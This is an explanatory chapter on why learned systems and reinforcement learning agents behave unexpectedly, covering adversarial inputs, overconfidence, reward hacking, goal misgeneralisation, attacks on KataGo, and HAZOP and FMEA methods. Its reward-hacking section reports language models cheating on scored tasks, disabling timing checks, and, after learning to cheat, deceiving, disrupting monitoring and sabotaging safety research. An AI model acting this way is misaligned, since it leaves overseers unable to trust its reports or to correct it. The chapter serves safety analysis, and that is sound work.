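change in output = 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10

Suppose a network computes a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with every weight of size 0.1, and each pixel's brightness changes by 0.01. A viewer would hardly notice this 1 per cent change. If every change pushes the sum in the same direction, however, the sum shifts by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 10, which can easily overturn a decision. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their typical effect is √10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1, which is a hundred times smaller. Tests with random noise therefore give little idea of the worst case.

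Goodfellow and colleagues calculated the slope of a network's cost with respect to each input, whereas training uses the slope with respect to each weight. They then changed every input by a fixed amount in the direction that raised the cost. People could still read the altered images of handwritten digits, but one network got 89.4 per cent of them wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Training on altered images reduced the error rate to 17.9 per cent.

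The weighted sum shows how tiny changes can add up, but it does not fully explain deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that these networks respond less linearly to changes in the harmful direction than to changes in a random one.

Current robot models vary greatly in how well they tolerate ordinary image noise. In tests by Fei and colleagues, blur and similar distortions cut UniVLA's success rate from 95.2 to 25.3 per cent, while w²VLA later lost only half a percentage point. The distortions were not optimised against the models' weights, so even w²VLA's worst-case performance remains untested.

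The analyst needs to know how far the output can move when each input changes by no more than the sensor's normal error. For the lane-keeping car, that movement has to stay below 0.15 metres. The analyst also needs to know whether anyone with a motive to alter the input could do so. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) describes a study in which researchers made vision systems ignore stop signs by putting a few small stickers on the signs.

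### False confidence

Designers often hope that a network will at least signal when it is unsure. A classifier usually ends in a formula called the softmax, which turns its raw scores into numbers that add up to 1. For two scores, a and b, the confidence in the first label is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where e is about 2.718. Scores of (2, 0) give a confidence of 0.88, and scores of (10, 0) give 0.99995. The result depends only on the gap between the scores. Nothing in the formula measures whether the input resembles the training data.

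A classifier's confidence can even grow as the input moves away from the training data. The most common kind of network, whose units replace negative totals with zero, divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a linear function in each. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. Each score then changes at a constant rate, so the highest score draws further ahead of the rest and confidence rises. If the scores are (2, 0) at some distance and the constant terms are negligible, they are (10, 0) at five times that distance. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that confidence approaches 1 in almost every direction, under a condition that nearly all trained networks meet.

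The researchers also multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9 per cent. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on small colour photographs. The proof does not apply directly to camera images, because their brightness values have an upper limit. But when the researchers limited the enlarged values to the permitted range, both networks still gave more than 95 per cent confidence on nearly all the noise images. Special training against noise reduced that share to 3.4 per cent for the photograph network.

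More recent models also produce confidence scores that do not match their accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that answers questions about images, had an average confidence of 0.999 on 2,000 questions but got 55.6 per cent of them right, according to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026). The paper warns that how it calculated confidence from very short answers may account for part of the gap. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models become more overconfident as questions get harder, and are often underconfident on easy ones.

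In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), step-by-step reasoning usually made the output probabilities of image-and-language models a worse guide to accuracy. However, it improved a different measure, the agreement among repeated answers to the same question, in all 16 comparisons.

If the lane-keeping car hands over to the driver whenever the network's confidence falls below 0.9, an unfamiliar scene that produces a confidence of 0.999 would not trigger the handover. The analyst should find every safeguard that depends on the network's confidence and ask how the team checked that confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

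### Whether scale removes these causes

Many people expect these weaknesses to fade as models and data sets grow. A larger data set covers more situations and includes more counterexamples to coincidental patterns, and there is good evidence that it helps. In Cowling's experiment, one robot model succeeded in 1 of 40 trials after training on 12 demonstrations, and in 37 of 40 after training on 100. The best model in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* averaged 85 per cent success across six kinds of change.

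A larger model can be more accurate but vary more between copies. D'Amour and colleagues also tested an image classifier much larger than ResNet-50, pretrained on about 300 million images. On pixelated images, its accuracy was 55.5 per cent, against 19.7 for ResNet-50, and its copies differed less from one another. On images with reduced contrast, its accuracy was also far higher, but the standard deviation between copies was 1.9 points, against 0.8 for ResNet-50.

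*VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) reports that robotics models trained on millions of demonstrations still succeed much less often when the camera is in a new position. It attributes most of the loss to how the models represent space, and adapting existing models recovered much of their performance. This suggests that the usual training leaves some of their ability unused, and that fixing such failures does not always require more data.

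More data can also do harm. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera positions in the training data from two to ten, but gave each task its own position. The added variety created new shortcuts, and success in swapped combinations fell to zero. Most of these recent results come from open models, so they do not establish how the largest unreleased ones behave. They still imply that an analyst should not accept "we trained on more data" as a control without further detail. The condition that will change in use has to vary in the new data independently of the right answer, and the team has to test the retrained network under that condition.

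Even well-chosen data may solve only part of the problem. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trained a real robot with a method designed to make it tolerate camera changes, then tested it from camera positions not used in training. The robot succeeded in all 30 trials of a task with a laptop lid, but in only 14 of 30 when it had to align headphones precisely with a stand. With ordinary training on several camera views, it succeeded in 5 of 30 trials of the headphone task.

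## Why reinforcement learning agents take unexpected actions

A reinforcement learning agent's policy is usually a neural network, so it can go wrong in all the ways a lane detector can. Unlike a network that only labels images, the agent also takes actions that change its surroundings, and it was trained to favour whatever actions raised a score. Both differences add causes of unexpected behaviour.

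### Acting in sequence

An agent's actions affect its next input, whereas a program that sorts photographs has no influence on which photograph comes next. If the parcel robot turns left, its next camera image shows whatever is on the left. A slightly wrong action can therefore take the agent into a state a little unlike those it trained on, where its next action is likely to be slightly worse.

Suppose the robot is 1 centimetre off its usual path, and each step increases the deviation by a tenth. The first step adds 1 millimetre, which no test of single actions would flag. After 24 steps the robot is about 10 centimetres off its path, and after 48 steps almost a metre. If each step instead reduced the deviation by a tenth, it would shrink towards zero. Whether the deviation grows or shrinks depends on both the policy and the surroundings, so testers have to run the agent through whole trips,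 including some that start slightly off course.

Harm can also build up from actions that are each acceptable on their own. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses a simulated diabetic patient who receives insulin from an agent every five minutes. If a safety rule limited each dose to one unit, the agent could still give twelve units in an hour, and the total could be dangerous because insulin keeps working for hours.

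The analyst should ask how many steps each hazard can take to develop, and whether the safety constraints and tests cover sequences of that length.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well in a way its designers didn't want. It can happen without a malfunction, because the behaviour may be exactly what the reward function rewards.

Suppose a designer gives a racing agent 100 points for finishing, which takes 20 steps and ends the race. To encourage the agent along the way, the designer also gives points for hitting targets beside the track. At one spot the targets keep reappearing, so an agent that circles there collects 3 points at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two choices are worth

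finish: 100 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82

loop: 3 + 3 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.99² + … = 3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300

An agent following the optimal policy never finishes. Circling for a while and then finishing is no better, because leaving the loop at any step means giving up 300 points for 82.

Looping is worth more than finishing whenever the loop gives more than about 0.82 points per step, which a designer who compares 100 points with 3 could easily miss. At 3 points per step, looping is worth more at any discount factor, so changing the factor doesn't help. A time limit can hide the problem. If every race stops after 30 steps, the best policy circles for 10 steps and then finishes, so testers see every race completed. The endless loop appears only when the developers train the agent on longer races.

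*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

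DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which designers add to make a task easier to learn by rewarding steps towards completing it. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they take a particular mathematical form.

The analyst should look for the highest score that any behaviour could earn, including behaviour that never completes the task, and check whether the agent can collect any part of the reward repeatedly.

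### Flawed rewards and more capable agents

A flawed reward function may do no harm until the agent becomes good enough to exploit it. In their study with the simulated patient, Pan and Bhatia's team wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to an epidemic, giving insulin and playing a video game. They trained agents of different sizes on each one, then scored them on the "true" reward, which expressed what the designers wanted. Larger agents did worse on the true reward in five of the nine cases, and the decline was abrupt in four of those five.

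In one case where behaviour changed abruptly, an agent controlled a car joining a busy highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller agents merged and slowed the other cars slightly, while larger agents stopped the car on the ramp and never merged. As a hypothetical example, if 20 cars all travel at 25 metres per second after a merge, their average speed is 25. If one car stays stopped on the ramp and the other 19 travel at 28, the average rises to 26.6, even though the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

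Pan and colleagues sorted the flaws by what the designer had got wrong:

| Flaw in the reward function | Example | Cases in which larger agents did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| A different quantity in place of the intended one | Average speed instead of journey time | 3 of 4 |
| Right quantity, measured in too few places | Speed measured only near the merge | 1 of 1 |

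The researchers made up the nine cases, so the results cannot show how common each flaw is in practice. The remaining cases are not necessarily safe either. In the video game, making the agents larger did no harm when the reward penalised jerky movement too little, but training them for longer eventually lowered the true reward. More precise actions and better information also lowered it in some tasks.

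In most cases the flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated, so a designer could have compared them and found good agreement. Because the changes were abrupt, a smooth trend across small agents is also weak evidence of how a larger one will behave. After any increase in model size, training time, sensor quality or precision of control, the analyst should check whether the team has measured the intended outcome again, separately from the reward.

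### Reward hacking in language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason and write software, often by rewarding answers that pass automatic checks. Reward hacking has appeared here too, because an answer can pass a check without solving the problem.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports how often OpenAI's model o3 exploited flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task as intended. The model did this in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of software tasks. The behaviour was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks it eventually occurred in every run. METR's possible explanations include that the research tasks were harder and that they let the model see the whole scoring program. In one example, the model was asked to write a fast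 calculation routine. Its program instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, and disabled the part of the timing that would have shown how long the work took.

Unlike the agent in the boat race, language models have information about what a race is for. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan in the timing example followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces figures from another task, in which instructions made little difference. o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs with the original wording, 80 per cent when the prompt included "Please do not cheat," and 95 per cent when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so the differences between them mean little.

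A model receives no reward during such an evaluation, but METR treats the behaviour as evidence of what the model learned in training. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested that link more directly in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They compared four pairs of open models, each pair being a model before and after reinforcement learning, in eight situations where a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a file that should have held an article was empty, and the model could invent a summary that would pass a loose format check. In another, a customer service agent could withhold the rating link from angry customers.

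In all four pairs, the model exploited such openings more often after reinforcement learning, with increases of 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding situations and 43 per cent in the others, perhaps because much of the training had involved code. Part of the effect may be due to greater skill, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Telling a model not to exploit a particular feature of the task reduced the rate substantially but not to zero.

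Reward hacking persists in newer models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model had the highest cheating rate METR had recorded for any public model. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. It is not settled whether more capable models generally do more reward hacking. Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites several comparisons in which more capable models mostly cheated more and one in which they cheated less.

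Reward hacking can also affect behaviour outside the tasks where the model learned it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied this in November 2025. According to Rogero, a model that learned to cheat in training also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

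In a follow-up study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 tasks that its developers knew were open to cheating. They report that the model then took seriously harmful actions in simulated tests to get a high score, which it had not done before the training. They consider reward hacking in training a plausible contributor to real incidents, such as the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The model appeared well behaved in tests with no obvious scoring, so good behaviour in ordinary conversations may reveal little about how such a model acts when its work is being scored.

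For an agent of this kind, the analyst needs to know which checks on its work the agent can read or change, and whether the people relying on it could tell a faked success from a real one.

### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, beside a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

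During training, the goals "get the coin" and "go right" always led to the same place and the same reward, so the scores could not show which one the agent had learned. "Go to the wall" would have fitted the scores equally well. To distinguish "go right" from "go to the wall", the researchers made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

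The training method also used a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward would follow from each state. The critic gave its highest values to states just in front of the wall, and having a coin there made no clear difference. The two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin. An analyst who inspected only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

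More varied training can prevent this, but the amount of variety needed depends on the task. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. In a maze game where the agent had to reach cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over a fairly large area before the agent stopped relying on the corner.

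The substitute may also be a step towards the real goal. In another set of mazes, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, before opening the last chest, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

Goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking can look alike from outside, since in both the agent skilfully does something nobody wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, lists them among "synonymous or closely related concepts". The difference matters in a hazard analysis, because it determines where to look for the fault:

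| | Reward hacking | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the reward function | High | Low in the new situation |
| Reward function | Flawed | May be correct |
| When it can appear | During training | After the situation changes |
| Example | The boat circles for points | The figure runs past the coin |

If a system keeps computing the reward during use, a drop in the score can reveal a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. With the same monitoring, the circling boat would appear successful. Reviewing the reward function can reveal the boat's loop but not the CoinRun problem.

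Distribution shift can also leave an agent incompetent, which is often less dangerous than an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. A parcel robot that cannot cope with a new floor may stop or wander. But if every delivery in training went to the east end of the building, the robot may have learned to go east rather than to deliver parcels, and it may drive there at full speed through a door it should not use. The analyst should list what always accompanied success in training, then work out what an agent pursuing each item would do in the situations it will meet.

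### Adversarial policies

People and other machines can act on an agent's surroundings, and some may learn to exploit the agent. An adversarial policy is an agent trained to make one particular agent fail. The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by playing against itself. They trained an adversary in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query the copy's network but not read its weights. The first adversary got KataGo to end games early, when it was behind under the rules in use. The researchers blocked this attack with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary, which led KataGo to build a large ring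 of stones and then captured the whole ring.

The adversary played poorly and lost even to human amateurs. It beat KataGo because KataGo badly misjudged rings. For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture. A monitor based on this estimate would have raised the alarm too late. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

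KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. This nearly eliminated losses to the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began to win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and others, including one that alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. KataGo searches many possible continuations before each move, and more search makes it stronger. The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against these defences.

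| Defence | Search steps per move by KataGo | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Training on attack positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the adversaries and the amount of search differ. The 91 per cent came from an unrelated trick in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. The 81 per cent came from an adversary that used less than 5 per cent of the computing power that went into training the defended program. Defence made attacks harder when KataGo searched deeply, but never made them fail reliably.

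Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of network, which works from local patterns, with a transformer, which relates distant points on the board directly. Ring attacks still beat it. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two designs and cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70 to 24 per cent, but they measured this on 24 games from the original attack. The earlier defences also did well against known attacks but failed against newly trained ones.

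Go is a favourable case for defence because the rules are fixed, each player has few possible moves and KataGo is far stronger than any human. Even so, KataGo's strong average performance was a poor guide to its worst case. Outside games, people can exploit an agent without malice. Drivers might learn that an automated car always gives way and start cutting in front of it, which would put the car in situations that never arose in its training traffic. The analyst therefore asks who could gain by changing the agent's behaviour, and whether anyone has trained an opponent against the exact version that will go into use.

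### Unsafe exploration

To learn which actions work, an agent has to try some whose results it cannot predict. These trials can cause a loss before the system enters service. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes safe exploration as the problem of building agents that respect safety constraints during initial learning as well as in normal operation.

Many training methods make the agent take a random action now and then. Suppose the parcel robot trains in the real building and acts at random in 5 per cent of its steps, choosing among five actions. Beside the stairs, one of the five sends it over the edge, so the chance of a fall is 1 per cent for each step it spends there. If each trip includes three such steps, 100 trips include 300 of them, and the chance of at least one fall is

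1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

An agent that sometimes chooses actions at random can fall off an edge even if its policy has already learned to avoid it, because the random choice bypasses the policy. Increasing the penalty for falling would not change this.

Bragg and Habli (2018) point out in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* that limiting what an agent may try, to keep it from dangerous actions, can also prevent it from learning the safest course. For example, a robot that has never been near an edge has had no practice in backing away from one. Their paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, and it does not settle how tight the limits should be.

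The analyst should ask where and when the agent explores, and what prevents each hazard during that time without relying on the policy. The analyst should also check that the random actions stop when the system enters service.

### The gap between simulation and reality

Bragg and Habli suggest training agents in a simulator, where their mistakes do no harm. But a simulator simplifies the world, and the agent learns a policy that fits the simulator, so it may act unexpectedly where the real world differs.

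Reinforcement learning makes small inaccuracies matter more because it tends to use up any safety margin that reduces reward. The parcel robot needs 1.05 metres to stop on a dry floor. A cautious engineer might make it brake 1.20 metres from the stairs. An agent trained in a simulator with perfect brakes, and rewarded more for faster trips, may learn to brake at 1.10 metres. If the real brakes are 10 per cent weaker, the robot needs about 1.13 metres. It would still stop in time under the engineer's rule, but would go 3 centimetres too far under the agent's policy.

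Agents can also exploit errors in the simulator. In one of Pan and colleagues' tasks, an agent flew a plane in a video game and earned reward for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, so they scored highly without flying. This exploit is easy to see on a screen, but a policy that relies on a slightly wrong model of friction could appear to drive excellently in simulation and fail only on a real floor.

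Besides physical errors, the gap between simulation and reality can include differences in social values, as Bragg and Habli note. Simulated people may also behave more predictably than real ones. For everything the simulator leaves out or treats as perfect, the analyst should ask how much it can vary in the real system and how the agent behaves across that range. The analyst should also check whether unusually high scores in simulation come from physically impossible behaviour.

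### Learning after deployment

An agent that keeps learning after deployment can become unsafe even if it has no fault and its surroundings stay the same. Bragg and Habli explain why this undermines a conventional safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. The argument relies on predictions about the system's behaviour, and each update to the agent's policy can make those predictions false.

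The agent also influences its own training data. Langosco and colleagues note that updating a policy shifts its training distribution, since a changed policy visits different states. Suppose the robot has one bad trip past the lifts, perhaps because of a crowd, and learns to avoid that corridor. It then collects no more experience there, so nothing corrects its low estimate of the route. If a blocked passage later forces it past the lifts, it has to rely on old experience.

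A similar loop can run through successive versions of a model, even if each version stays fixed during use. Rogero recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. To give the model a "nerdy" personality, OpenAI had trained it with a second model that scored its answers. The second model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures, so the trained models mentioned them more often. OpenAI then used some of these models' answers to train later models, which strengthened the habit. This habit was harmless, but a dangerous one could pass between versions in the same way.

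Bragg and Habli propose a safety argument in which every change must leave the system either in a safe configuration or able to move safely into a restricted fail-safe state. They would also monitor for early signs that the system is drifting towards danger, which requires knowing which signs to look for. An analyst should therefore establish which parts of the agent can change after release, what data can change them, and which tests a new version must pass before it controls anything.

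## Examining the learned component with FMEA and HAZOP

Two older methods help analysts organise the search for the causes described so far, from shortcuts in the training data to flawed reward functions. Both examine a system one piece at a time. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts consider how each function or flow in a design could deviate from what the designers intended. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part or process step can fail and trace the effects.

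The example for both methods is SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published its code, requirements and safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When the car is less than four seconds from hitting one, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a neural network that detects pedestrians. If the network detects a pedestrian, a "safety cage" checks whether the image resembles the training data, and if it does, the car brakes at full force. The developers limited SMIRK to rural roads in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 kilometres per hour and at most one pedestrian.

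The hazard workshop identified two hazards. In the first, the car misses a pedestrian and does not brake, but an attentive driver still can. In the second, called "ghost braking," the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. This can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

### HAZOP of the network's output

Chemical engineers developed HAZOP in the 1970s for plants in which a pipe might carry too much fluid, too little or none. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) divide the procedure into four steps in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. First, the team settles the scope and brings in experts, who for SMIRK might include a machine-learning engineer and a brake engineer. It then divides the system into nodes, each with a function, and draws the flows between them. Next, it combines guide words, such as "no" or "late," with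 each node's attributes to identify possible deviations from the design. Finally, it records the hazards, causes and safeguards for each deviation that could do harm.

For the pedestrian network, the flow to examine is its output, a report of a pedestrian at a certain position. The limits in the last column of this table come from SMIRK's requirements, and the other entries are illustrative.

| Guide word and deviation | Possible cause | Effect on the car | Safeguard | SMIRK's limit |
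|---|---|---|---|---|
| No: pedestrian not detected | Few people in similar clothes in the training data | Does not brake | Driver brakes | 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 m |
| As well as: false detection | Traffic cone shares features with a person | Brakes hard for no reason | Safety cage rejects unfamiliar images | 0.1% false detections per image |
| Late: detection comes too late | Overloaded computer | Brakes, but hits the person faster | Alarm when an image takes too long | At least 10 images per second |
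| Intermittent: detection comes and goes | Network's score hovers around its threshold | Starts braking late or releases the brakes | Program remembers recent detections | At most 1 miss in 5 images, in 99% of sequences |
| Other than: wrong position | Camera has shifted in its mount | Treats a person in its path as beside it | Comparison with the radar's position | Within 50 cm |

The limit on intermittent detection turns out to be stricter than the limit on missed pedestrians. Suppose the network misses 7 per cent of pedestrian images and the misses are independent of one another. The chance of at most one miss in five images is

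0.93⁵ + 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.96

which falls short of the required 99 per cent. The miss rate would have to drop to about 3.3 per cent. In practice, misses are unlikely to be independent, because a network that overlooks an unusual coat in one image will probably overlook it in the next. The car may then never brake, even though the average miss rate looks acceptable.

The chance of a false detection also grows with the number of images. If a traffic cone stays on a collision course for two seconds before the driver steers round it, the network processes 20 images of it. At a false detection rate of 0.1 per cent per image, and again assuming independence, the chance of at least one false detection is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 per cent per cone.

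The team should also apply guide words to the safeguards. SMIRK's safety cage is meant to prevent ghost braking, and applying "more" to it gives the deviation "rejects too many images." If a real pedestrian looks unusual enough, the cage may discard a correct detection and cause the other hazard, a failure to brake for a pedestrian.

For a reinforcement learning agent, the deviations include "no braking" and "braking too late." An analyst can also apply guide words to the reward function. With "more," for example, the analyst asks whether the agent can collect the same reward repeatedly, as the boat in CoastRunners did.

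### HAZOP at three levels

A HAZOP of the output can show that missing a pedestrian would be dangerous, but it helps little in finding what in the training would cause the miss. Qi's team therefore carries out a HAZOP at three levels. The system level covers the user, the hardware and the data passing between components. The lifecycle level covers building the network, including collecting data, labelling it and choosing training settings. The innermost level covers the network's layers, individually if there are five or fewer and in blocks if there are more. Deviations at the lifecycle and innermost levels can cause harm only through the rest of the system, so Qi's team calls the results of these deviations "latent hazards."

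They also adapt the guide words. "Less" and "more" refer to amounts of data instead of volumes of fluid, and "part of" refers to an incomplete structure, definition or setting. They add five words: "wrong," "invalid," "incomplete," "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered, and "incapable" for data that nobody can label.

Their case study is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to find a dock. These are some of its findings:

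| Level | Deviation | Result | Cause | Suggested safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | No data from camera to network | Erratic path | Brief sensor dropout | Acoustic guidance as a second source |
| Lifecycle | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | Labelling mistake | Check of the labels |
| Lifecycle | Attack during data collection | Poisoned training data | Contaminated input | Check of where the data came from |
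| Innermost | Wrong feature extraction | Units that always output zero | Training steps too large | Smaller training steps |

The system-level finding is specific enough to act on because it links a lost signal to a dangerous path and to a second sensor. The findings at the other levels are vaguer. "Low prediction accuracy" does not identify which errors would cause a collision, and any competent team would follow much of the advice about layers without a hazard analysis. Qi and colleagues assume that safeguards are easier to provide at the higher levels, and they let a team skip the innermost level if the other two have dealt with every hazard.

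Connecting the levels is harder. The paper matches guide words across levels, so "no localisation" at one level prompts the team to check for a link with "no action" at another. It acknowledges that the choice of words is subjective, and the team will miss the link if two experts describe the same cause differently. It also sketches a Bayesian network, a diagram for calculating how one event changes the probability of others, but uses made-up probabilities. The paper reports no repeat of the analysis by a second team, and it leaves out the reinforcement learning system that plans the vehicle's movements.

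### FMEA of the development process

FMEA first appeared in an American military standard in 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), from the German car industry's quality centre, sets out the seven steps of the current procedure. For SMIRK's network, they could go as follows:

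1. Plan the project and decide what the analysis covers.
2. Describe the structure: radar, camera, network, safety cage and brakes.
3. State each part's function, such as "report every pedestrian in the car's path."
4. Trace each failure. The failure mode is "does not report a pedestrian," the effect is "car does not brake," and one cause is "too few people in dark clothes in the training data."
5. Record the existing controls and rate the risk.
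6. Assign further actions to named people with deadlines, then rate the risk again.
7. Document the results.

In step 4, analysts normally look for causes in smaller parts, such as the seals and pistons of a brake. Learned software is hard to divide like this, as Zeller points out in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, a Siemens case study.

Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, avoid this difficulty by examining how a team makes the network instead of the finished product. They adapt process FMEA, which factories use to study each step of production, and apply it to eleven steps of machine learning, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release. A template lists failure modes, causes and countermeasures for each step. Three of its failures are especially relevant to unexpected behaviour:

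- Data requests arrive late, so the model learns from outdated information, such as images from the wrong season. The countermeasure is to set limits on when and where the data may come from.
- The team validates the model on data derived from its training data and gains false confidence. The countermeasure is an independent data set. This resembles the flaw that Poh and colleagues found in the NAVSIM driving benchmark.
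- The model keeps learning after release and picks up something wrong that validation does not catch. The countermeasure is to disable such learning.

Other entries are weaker. The paper recommends automatic tuning of settings to address the choice of an unsuitable algorithm, but tuning may leave the wrong algorithm in place. For poorly designed input features, it recommends documenting changes to the data, which helps someone trace the mistake later but does not prevent it. A team that fills in every row of the template without checking whether each countermeasure fits its failure could leave the risk unchanged.

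Five of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and the sixth works for the testing company TÜV Rheinland. Torc therefore has a commercial interest in the method, which the paper recommends as evidence of a rigorous development process. The paper leaves demonstrating the method's benefits to future work.

*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as proven in practice and illustrates it with self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots. It adds a "Step Zero" for defining the problem and analysing the hazards of the whole system. A team needs this step because it cannot tell which missing images matter until it has listed the system's hazards. The paper also adds a step for constructing correct labels or reward signals, so the analysis can cover reward hacking.

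### Why the risk priority number misleads

An FMEA can have hundreds of rows, so the team needs to decide which to deal with first. The traditional score is the risk priority number, or RPN:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Each factor is a rank from 1 to 10. A severity of 10 means someone could be seriously hurt, an occurrence of 10 means the cause arises very often, and a detection of 10 means the existing checks would almost certainly miss it. Torc's 2025 template still includes this score.

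Suppose a version of SMIRK also warns the driver before it brakes. A team might rate two of its failures as follows, using made-up ranks:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network misses a pedestrian in dark clothes | 10 | 3 | 8 | 240 |
| Network mistakes posters for people and sounds needless warnings | 5 | 8 | 7 | 280 |

The needless warnings rank above the missed pedestrian, although only the missed pedestrian can kill.

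The RPN is flawed because it multiplies ranks, which give an order but not a distance. A severity of 10 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 5. Occurrence ranks have the same problem. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses a scale that runs from a frequency below 0.01 per cent to one above 5 per cent, a 500-fold range. If ten ranks divide this range into equal proportions, each step roughly doubles the frequency, but moving from rank 1 to rank 2 doubles the RPN, while moving from rank 9 to rank 10 raises it by only 11 per cent.

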